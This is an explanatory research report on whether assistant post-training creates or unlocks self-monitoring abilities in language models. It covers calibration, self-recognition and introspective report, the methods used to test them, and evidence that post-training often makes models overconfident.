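# Whether assistant post-training creates self-monitoring in language models or unlocks it

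## What assistant post-training is and what self-monitoring means

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build assistants in two steps. They first train the network to predict text, using trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to answer requests, and this second step is called post-training. Assistants show several abilities that look like self-knowledge. They can give a confidence level for an answer, decline a question they cannot answer, identify their own writing and sometimes report on what is happening inside them. Researchers disagree about whether post-training creates these abilities or only makes usable something that text prediction had already produced.

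### How developers make an assistant

The process is easiest to study in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its makers released their data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version on 5.9 trillion tokens. At each position in a document, the model gives a probability q to the token that actually follows. The loss at that position is −ln q, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

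This loss already bears on self-monitoring because it penalizes overconfidence. Suppose only two tokens can follow in some context, and one of them follows 70% of the time. A model that gives that token a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61 nats (the unit for loss measured with natural logarithms), while a model that gives it 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.39 nats. Expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

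A base model continues documents. If the prompt is only a question, the model may answer it or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Researchers therefore usually test a base model with a prompt that looks like a document containing a few solved examples, and treat the continuation as the model's answer.

But the Olmo 3 base model was trained on more than ordinary documents. After the main training run, its developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens, a stage they call midtraining. About 6% of that text is instruction data and about 8% is "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning written by other models. Some of the traces come from tasks meant to exercise "self-awareness" and the habit of checking one's own work. The developers left out the special markers that separate chat turns, so the base model was trained on the content of assistant dialogue without its format.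 If this base model has some self-monitoring ability, the ability may not come from plain web text. The same uncertainty applies to other recent base models, whose developers mostly disclose less about their data.

Post-training of the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, then has three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token prediction on about 2.27 million example responses to requests. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning in these responses. Only 290 of the prompts are about Olmo's own identity. SFT makes the model more likely to respond as these teacher models would. This is a problem for self-knowledge because any doubt in a teacher's response reflects what the teacher knew, and the student may know more or less.

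Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured as changes since the stage began. Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Continuing SFT on the preferred responses lowered a development checkpoint's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Training on the contrast between responses can therefore improve a model even when imitating the preferred ones makes it worse.

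In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on responses it has written itself, called on-policy text. It writes a group of responses to each of about 105,000 prompts, and a checker scores each response. The training signal for a response is its reward minus the group's average, A = r − mean(r), so text from above-average responses becomes more likely and text from below-average ones less likely. The method is called RLVR when the reward comes from an automatic check and RLHF when it comes from human preferences. Olmo's checker for mathematics gives 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, while for open-ended chat another language model scores the response between 0 and 1. At this stage, what the model can and cannot do affects its own training. But in mathematics a wrong answer and an admission of not knowing both earn 0, so the reward does not favour the admission.

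Olmo 3 has two other lines, Instruct and RL-Zero. Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning, starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and goes through all three stages with different data. Its SFT set includes 200,000 simulated tool-use conversations, including some in which the assistant refuses because it lacks the information or tools. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RL directly to the base model.

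When an experiment finds that an ability appears "at the DPO stage", the cause may be the preference pairs the developers chose rather than DPO as a method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much the models' answers to the same prompt vary in meaning. In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO removed 4%. In the Instruct line, which used the same methods with different data, SFT removed 38% and DPO removed 23%. The two lines are not fully independent, because Instruct starts from a Think checkpoint.

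### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Several of the experiments on self-monitoring measure a model's internal states. As text passes through a model, each layer computes a state at every token position. Each state is a list of numbers, called activations. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 32 layers, and its state at each position has 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the state it receives, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model computes next-token probabilities from the state at the last position after the final layer. Information about a text can therefore be present in the activations at the text's positions without reaching the positions where the model produces its answer. The step by which such information reaches the model's words is called the readout.

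A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about a property, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher collects activations h for many labelled inputs, say true and false statements, fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for one class and low for the other, and then scores new inputs. If the probe classifies the new inputs accurately, a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the property, but the model itself may not use the property for anything.

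A steering vector can test whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations. For example, a researcher can make a vector by averaging the activations over texts about the sea and subtracting the average over other texts. The researcher then adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model runs. If the model starts writing about ships and tides, that direction influences its output.

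Both tools work because many properties correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space. Researchers can compare these directions in a base model and its tuned version. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the direction separating true from false statements is nearly the same before and after post-training, but the direction governing refusal of harmful requests is different.

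### The forms of self-monitoring

In this report, self-monitoring means any process by which a model's output or behaviour both depends on and tracks facts about its own knowledge, text or internal state. Ending every answer with "I may be wrong" doesn't count as self-monitoring, because the phrase appears whether or not the model is wrong.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy across a set of answers, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A single answer cannot be calibrated on its own. Confidence can be measured from the model's output probabilities or from what it states in words, and the two may differ. For example, given the prompt "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? (A) oxygen (B) nitrogen (C) argon. Answer:", a model might give the token B a probability of 0.9, or an assistant might write "Nitrogen, and I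 am 90% sure."

A model "knows what it knows" if its behaviour distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it cannot. For example, it writes "1867" when asked "In what year was Marie Curie born?", but "I have no information about a person of that name" when asked the same about Orla Venncastle, a chemist who does not exist. A model that declines both questions has shown caution, but not that it can tell them apart.

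Self-recognition is the ability to distinguish one's own text from text written by others. To test it, a researcher shows a model two summaries of the same news article, one written by the model and one by a journalist, and asks, "Which of these did you write, 1 or 2?" The researcher knows who wrote each summary and can check the answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Introspective report, the most contested form, covers a model's statements about its internal state or dispositions. In the concept-injection version, a researcher adds the steering vector for the sea and asks, "Do you notice an unusual thought, and if so, what is it about?" A correct answer would be "Yes, something about the ocean," but this is weak evidence of introspection unless the model also answers no when the researcher has added nothing. In the behavioural version, a developer might train a model on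 choices between bets, always rewarding the riskier one, with no text that describes the habit. If the model is then asked "How much do you like risk, from 0 to 100?", an answer of "85" would match the preference it was trained to have.

A model can have any of these without the others. If it is right on 60% of questions and states 60% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that states 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong would distinguish them perfectly despite being very poorly calibrated. Self-recognition could rest only on familiarity with a style, which would require no access to internal states. General ability does not guarantee self-recognition either. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports that, in pilot work, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of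 its own chat messages as AI-written.

### Two hypotheses and the ground between them

According to the elicitation hypothesis, the base model already has a self-monitoring ability, and post-training makes it usable. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, the base model already computes, for example, how likely it is to be right, and its output depends on that quantity in a suitable context. Post-training makes that context the default. Pretraining gives some reason to believe this, because the loss favours probabilities that reflect the model's own uncertainty, and the training text includes millions of people hedging, admitting ignorance and describing their states of mind. A base model therefore has the vocabulary of self-report and perhaps the internal signal to report, and connecting the two may take very little training.

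The elicitation hypothesis comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, stated for abilities in general: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches which format to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 curated examples, and human judges rated its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. But judges of chat responses reward style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. A GPT-4o judge preferred the first model's responses to mathematics questions 84% of the time, although that model solved 15% of them and the second solved 47%. Raghavendra and colleagues called the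 hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concluded that superficial changes account for much of alignment, especially in safety and detoxification, but not all of it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, redefined the claim in terms of the length of the shortest program that brings a pretrained model to a given score. None of this work is about self-monitoring, so the elicitation hypothesis needs separate evidence.

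The acquisition hypothesis is that post-training builds a self-monitoring ability that the base model lacks. In its strongest form, no prompt can draw the ability out of the base model, because the mechanism is missing. The people who wrote the pretraining text were reporting on themselves. When someone writes "I don't remember" in a forum post, the words depend on that person's memory, not on what the network has stored or on its internal state, so learning to predict them doesn't train the network to tie such words to its own condition. The network's own knowledge first makes a systematic difference to which words training favours when it is trained on its own responses. However, developers such as Olmo's reward correct mathematics and helpful chat, not accurate reports of internal states, so proponents of the hypothesis have to explain why an ability to make such reports would arise as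 a by-product.

These arguments do not apply equally to every form of self-monitoring. The argument from the loss applies directly to next-token probabilities but hardly at all to concept injection, because pretraining does not involve adding a vector to the activations and checking whether the text mentions it. It would not be surprising if post-training unlocked calibration but created the ability to give some kinds of introspective report.

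Mixed positions are also possible, and may well be more realistic. In one, a probe can read the signal in the base model's activations, but the model's output doesn't reflect it until post-training connects the two. In the other, post-training suppresses an ability the base model already had. The base model might show some sensitivity to its own states, and post-training might then teach it to deny having any, or to sound sure of everything.

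Laubrock's experiments suggest that post-training can make a model's answers reflect its internal information better or worse. The experiments tested judgements about texts, not about the model itself. Probes could distinguish true from false negated statements in every model tested, but several base models answered poorly until post-training fixed their answers. Probes also distinguished German texts written by people from those written by AI well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average.

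## How to tell an unlocked ability from a created one

The two hypotheses disagree about whether the base model already has an ability, and "has" can mean several things. A useful criterion must require more than some chance of producing the right output, because a language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, including an accurate report of its own uncertainty.

### Accessible support and task complexity

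*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. The type of training doesn't show which has happened. SFT on a stronger model's responses can add behaviour the base model never produces, while RL may only amplify behaviour the base model already produces occasionally.

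Many RL methods reward good responses and penalize the model for moving far from the base model. Let p₀ be the base model's probability for a response to some prompt, R the reward and β the weight of the penalty. For two responses a and b, the best policy q under this objective satisfies

ln [q(a)/q(b)] = ln [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

Suppose the base model cannot answer a question. It fabricates an answer with probability 0.5 and admits ignorance with probability 0.01, and β is 0.1. The first term on the right is ln 0.02, or −3.91, so the admission needs a reward advantage of 0.39 to become as likely as the fabrication. The admission is 15% as likely as the fabrication with an advantage of 0.2, and eight times as likely with 0.6. A modest change in reward can therefore make a behaviour look new when the base model already produced it once in a hundred tries. If the base probability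 were one in a billion, the admission would need an advantage of 2.0, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1. Training would also almost never sample an admission, so it could rarely reward one.

Li and Liu add an intermediate case, in which a behaviour requires a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes. Reaching it may take search, tools or rewards for partial progress. They also concede that there is no unique way to estimate accessible support, so a researcher who draws a hundred samples and one who draws a million can reach different verdicts on the same model without either being wrong.

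Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a more definite measure, task complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when the program can use the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. No algorithm can compute the true minimum, so they report the length of the shortest program they found, which is an upper bound.

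For the base version of Olmo 3 7B, the best score found on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 67.6%, and reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits (roughly 600 kilobytes). The best score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, took about 25 million bits. For the post-trained model, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) improved scores little. This looks like elicitation, because the base model could already perform well with a long enough program, and post-training made the necessary program much shorter. But Olmo's developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, which may explain part of the effect. For SmolLM3, a smaller open model, post-training also raised the best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than shorten the program.

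### Sensitivity and response bias

Neither criterion directly applies to self-monitoring, because self-monitoring requires the output to depend on an internal fact about the model. "I don't know" is the right answer only if the model that writes it doesn't know. A base model that writes the sentence once in a hundred tries has it in its accessible support, but it might write it as often about Marie Curie as about a chemist who does not exist. Repeated sampling, a natural check for a rare ability, doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, because a large enough sample will contain both answers whatever the model's internal state.

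The reweighting formula doesn't settle the question either. If training favours admissions of ignorance by the same amount on every question, the log-odds of an admission rise equally on every question, and the model gets no better at separating what it knows from what it doesn't. In the formula, a reward that favours admissions only where the model would be wrong does improve this separation, but the formula assumes training can set the probabilities for each prompt freely. A real network has to work out which questions it would get wrong, including questions that weren't in its training data. The two hypotheses disagree about whether the base model already computes something that would help it do this.

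Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, supplies the missing distinction. It models an observer who says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence lies in the two conditions, and response bias is where the observer has set the threshold. Let H be the rate of yes answers when the signal is present, F the rate when it is absent, and z the function that converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models about when to act, gives the formulas:

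d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity, and a positive c means reluctance to say yes.

Suppose a researcher injects a concept in half of the trials and asks each time whether the model notices anything. One model says yes in 60% of the trials with an injection and in 60% of those without. Its d′ is 0, so its answers carry no information about the injection. Another model says yes in 60% and 20% of the trials, which gives a d′ of 1.10. The detection rate alone would give both models the same score. Published injection results for base models resemble those of the first model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that base models do not discriminate between the two kinds of trial, and in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) none of them scored above zero once false alarms were subtracted.

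Response bias can also hide sensitivity. If post-training has taught an assistant to deny having internal states, it may say no in every trial, and counting its answers will reveal nothing. The probabilities it assigns to each answer may still differ between conditions. Laubrock used these probabilities in the experiments on recognizing AI-written text. With a plain prompt, models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions, but the strength of their preference for that answer still varied from text to text. Laubrock ranked the texts by this preference and calculated d′ from the ranking.

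Some d′ values were clearly negative. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper segments, which means it ranked an AI-written segment as more AI-like than a human one in only about 24% of pairs. Bias cannot cause this, because it shifts every text's score by the same amount. The model responded to relevant features of the text, but in the wrong direction. This problem needs a different fix from a lack of information, and a raw accuracy score may not distinguish the two.

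### The tests and their limits

A researcher can give the same prompt to the base model and to the checkpoint after each stage of post-training. On summaries of textbook chapters, Laubrock found that the d′ of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and stayed near zero through every later stage. The prompt has to be identical because switching to a chat format for the tuned model would change both the prompt and the model. The comparison can show at which stage d′ changed, but not whether that stage built a mechanism, connected one or suppressed one. The result can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Across three wordings, post-training lowered d′ by 0.29 on average, but d′ fell under all three in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type.

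A base model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer, so one safeguard is to check how much probability it puts on the permitted answers. Laubrock set the minimum at 30%. On negated statements, two Gemma 3 base models put only 18% and 25% on the permitted answers, so their poor scores on those statements are weak evidence of what they can do.

Solved examples in the prompt often improve a model's performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with no adaptation, while a program of only 4,358 bits raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Laubrock placed 16 labelled examples before each chat message and improved the sensitivity of the answers in 8 of 11 conditions, though using only two examples hardly helped.

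If a prompt makes a base model's answers track what it really knows, that is about the most direct evidence that the ability was already there, because the weights haven't changed. Researchers still have to rule out the possibility that the model learned a surface rule from the examples in the prompt. If all the invented people in those examples have odd surnames, the model could answer "unknown" for any odd surname without using what it knows. Failure is much harder to interpret, because a better prompt might work.

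The standard objection to probing is that the model may never use what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this on artificial tasks where some property of the input was irrelevant to the right answer. Probes still recovered the property well above chance, even when it was distributed as random noise, so networks evidently encode some things incidentally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that a probe may be detecting a different property that correlates with the target. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes, which must then be tested by intervention.

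*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarizes several partial remedies. Researchers can train the same probe on arbitrary labels to see how accurate it can get by memorizing. They can also remove the property from the activations and compare the change in the model's behaviour with the change from removing equally many random directions. Earlier work with this second method concluded that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

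Another problem, especially for self-monitoring, is that a probe may detect information that is also available from the text alone. On the chat messages, Laubrock's probes reached a median d′ of 1.35, while a classifier that saw only word frequencies reached 1.73. The probes therefore needed no information specific to the model. Similarly, a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting how obscure the question is, which an outside reader could also judge. Successful probing of a base model counts against the claim that it lacks the information altogether, but doesn't establish that the model monitors itself.

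One test is to find a direction in the base model's activations and add it to the tuned model's. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tried this with backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes "Wait" and tries another approach. They took reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it came from. They then made a steering vector from the base model's activations shortly before each backtrack. Adding this vector to the tuned model made it backtrack more, about as much as a vector made from the tuned model's own activations did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

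The two models share a representation, but it leads to backtracking only in the tuned one. This result fits the mixed position, in which pretraining supplies a representation and post-training connects it to behaviour. It does not prove that the base model could already backtrack. It is also unclear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues found it active across much of the text, including where no backtracking followed, and adding random noise to the tuned model also produced some extra "Waits".

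Laubrock swapped whole internal states between checkpoints instead of a single direction. When post-training had improved a model's judgements of negated statements, swapping the states at the positions after the statement transferred the improvement between checkpoints by the middle layers. This suggests a change in how the model reads out stored information. In earlier layers, the states of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of four models, so the results do not fully separate changes in stored information from changes in readout.

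If training on a handful of examples produces an ability, most of it was presumably there already. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) estimate how much generalizable information training adds to the weights. They record the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, subtract the final model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences.

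For example, suppose a model starts by guessing yes-or-no labels, with a loss of 0.69 nats per label, and ends at 0.20. If the loss stays at 0.69 for ten examples and then drops to 0.20, the loss above the final level totals 4.9 nats, or about 7 bits. If it falls steadily over 10,000 examples, the total is about 3,500 bits. Both cases have the same starting and final scores, but the first looks much more like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can be indistinguishable before training.

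A model that improves after a few training examples did not necessarily have the ability beforehand. A single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule the trainer wants, and learning the answer format also produces quick early improvement. A researcher therefore needs a control group trained on the same format with uninformative labels.

Laubrock ran such controls on the OLMo 2 7B base model. Each version trained on the same 20,000 conversations, and most also received 1,994 judgements of German news articles. With correct labels for human and AI authorship, the model improved on the separate newspaper and textbook texts but ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked them the wrong way round, and the tuned model's answers followed the probe's. The short training had tied the answer to features of AI-written news.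 If Laubrock had tested only newspapers and textbooks, it would have looked as if a little training had unlocked a general ability to recognize AI text.

### Whether text prediction gives a model reason to observe itself

None of these tests is decisive alone, so it also matters how plausible self-monitoring is in a base model. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a forum essay, makes the fullest case that predicting other people's words doesn't train a network to observe itself. It argues that a base model needs to model the author of a text far more than itself. A person might predict another person by looking inward, because human minds work alike, but a network's internal workings are probably too unlike a human writer's for this to help.

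The essay also questions whether post-training would produce introspection. RLHF rewards knowing what users like. A sense of uncertainty might help a model give truthful answers, but in the essay's view that requires nothing as rich as introspection. On automatically checked tasks, a model would benefit from noticing that an attempt is going badly, but it can do that by rereading what it has written, as it would when criticizing someone else's work. Even if training did produce one useful form of introspection, there would be little reason to expect it to produce others.

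Tests that depend on self-report could also underestimate a base model's ability to monitor itself, because the model may not use "I" to refer to itself. An assistant transcript looks much like a forum thread, in which "I" is always some other writer, so even a model that could observe itself might not include its observations in what the assistant says.

A commenter on the essay calls learning to predict other people's introspection "training in acting". The commenter adds that if a network's processes were similar enough to human ones, observing itself might be the easiest way to imitate a person who introspects. Where its processes differ from human ones, the network would have to hide what it observed to imitate the person well.

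*Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, another forum post, raises a similar worry that imitation might teach a model never to introspect when asked, even if it could. Its example is that models miscount the tokens in a sentence, although the count should be salient to them. A commenter doubted that it would be, because little in training would push a model to keep an exact count. Models may therefore lack the ability altogether, which makes the example weak evidence for a hidden one.

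The same post argues that RL changes the incentive, because a reasoning model that notices it doesn't know something can say so in its reasoning and avoid making up an answer. Noticing may also be more efficient than memorizing which questions are too hard. *How I stopped being sure* suggests that training for character, safety and agentic work may reward introspection-like abilities as well. The strength of these incentives depends on the reward. When a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, as in Olmo 3's mathematics training, noticing a gap in its knowledge increases the model's reward only if it leads to a better attempt.

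The skeptical argument is weaker for simpler kinds of self-monitoring. Besides producing calibrated probabilities, a network that predicts text may need to compute something like whether it has seen a name before, because that affects how specific its next words should be. Post-training would then only have to link the word "unknown" to the result. The argument also gives the acquisition hypothesis limited support, because it casts doubt on introspection both before and after post-training. If an assistant can introspect, the argument does little to show where the ability came from.

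## Calibrated answer probabilities in base and tuned models

Pretraining encourages calibration more directly than any other form of self-monitoring, because the loss is lowest when next-token probabilities match actual frequencies. If base models have any self-monitoring ability, they should have this one. The evidence suggests that they do, and that post-training usually makes their calibration worse.

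### Measuring calibration

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question, where a researcher can read the model's probability for each letter and treat it as the model's confidence in that option. The researcher then groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

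ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 0.75, which is 0.15 below the model's confidence, and accuracy in the second is 0.6, which equals its confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

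ECE values from different papers are often not comparable, because some researchers count only the model's top answer and others count every option, including the wrong ones that the model rightly considers unlikely. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is informative. The model in the example is right 69 times out of 100, so it could get an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 0.69. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) contrasts ECE in this respect with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The Brier score is 0.214 for the constant 0.69, and a slightly better 0.209 for a model that gives the two groups 0.75 and 0.6.

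### Base models are calibrated about meanings

In an early Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse. These models predate ChatGPT, when the web contained little assistant dialogue to learn from, so their calibration probably came from predicting ordinary text.

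Open questions are harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Pretraining penalizes errors about tokens, so it isn't obvious that a model should be calibrated about meanings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, which draws each token from the model's unmodified probabilities. A program or another language model reduced each response to its core answer, and for factual questions the language model also judged which core answers meant the same thing. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group of matching answers. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7.

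Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical. Five solved examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer).

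Across more than 650 experiments, only base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated, and it made little difference whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so a base model that gets most questions wrong tends to have suitably low confidence. The tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

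### Why text prediction would produce this

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by showing how a miscalibrated model could lower its loss. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model gives its top answer a confidence of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string that expresses that answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the model's confidence to 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on the choice between the top answer and everything else would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question, and the rest would stay the same. Training to minimize this loss should already have made such an easy improvement.

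Their argument has three steps, and they prove only the one that links calibration to the loss. Let c be the model's confidence in its top answer, and let r be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An adjustment is a rule τ(c) that raises or lowers the log-weight of all strings with the top meaning, depending only on c. If the model applies a tiny fraction ε of this adjustment, its expected loss changes at the rate

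d(loss)/dε = E[τ(c) · (c − r)]

If accuracy is 0.6 where confidence is 0.7, an adjustment that slightly lowers confidence only at that level reduces the loss. If confidence equals accuracy at every level, the loss's initial rate of change is zero for every adjustment, and because the loss is convex, larger adjustments don't help either. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. This result holds for any way of grouping strings, not only by meaning.

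The next step is to assume that pretraining makes every improvement the model could easily learn. An earlier theorem supports a weaker version of this, but nobody has proved it for real language models. The assumption is plausible because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care about accuracy, which may be why some of those classifiers are badly overconfident.

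The adjustment also has to be easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change each token's probability according to how likely that token is to lead to Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could do this if it received the original token probabilities and the model's chances, at the start and at the current token, of ending up at its top answer. The proof shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, provided those chances are available, but not that training would find it.

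The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it cannot identify the right one. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained these weights to output, immediately after a grade-school mathematics problem, the core answers that the original model would have given. They tested each model with three response styles, making 15 cases. The original model was well calibrated in the cases where the trained weights predicted its answers well. Both prediction and calibration were poor in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

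Chain-of-thought breaks calibration because the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models become underconfident. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often came from only a modest majority of the chains, or less. If 30 of 50 chains reach the same answer and the others scatter, the confidence is 0.6, although such answers are nearly always right. The same base models were calibrated when they answered directly, so changing the prompt can ruin calibration even when the weights stay the same.

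The theory covers only questions similar to the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because the most common answer to its questions in human text is often false. But Kadavath and colleagues found that their large base models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the options, so the format of a question may matter as much as its subject.

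### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model was much less well calibrated. Few developers have published anything similar since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models.

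Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base and officially released tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
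| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but ECE rose 5- to 32-fold. If the tuned Gemma-3-27B is overconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 0.48 with 47.8% accuracy implies an average confidence of about 96%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu and colleagues found that the Gemma 3 family's average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. *DiCal* (2026) reports the same pattern on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B, where the base version is well calibrated and the post-trained versions are overconfident.

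Rewards would have this effect because they favour always giving the likelier answer. Suppose a model assigns answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. The expected cross-entropy loss would be lowest at q = 0.6. A penalty for moving away from the base model reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

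This suggests that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the cross-entropy loss, should harm calibration less than direct preference optimisation (DPO) or reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this with three related versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained with both SFT and DPO was significantly worse calibrated than the base model and the SFT-only version. But SFT can also harm calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned several base models on a standard instruction dataset, and the models' calibration on MMLU got worse.

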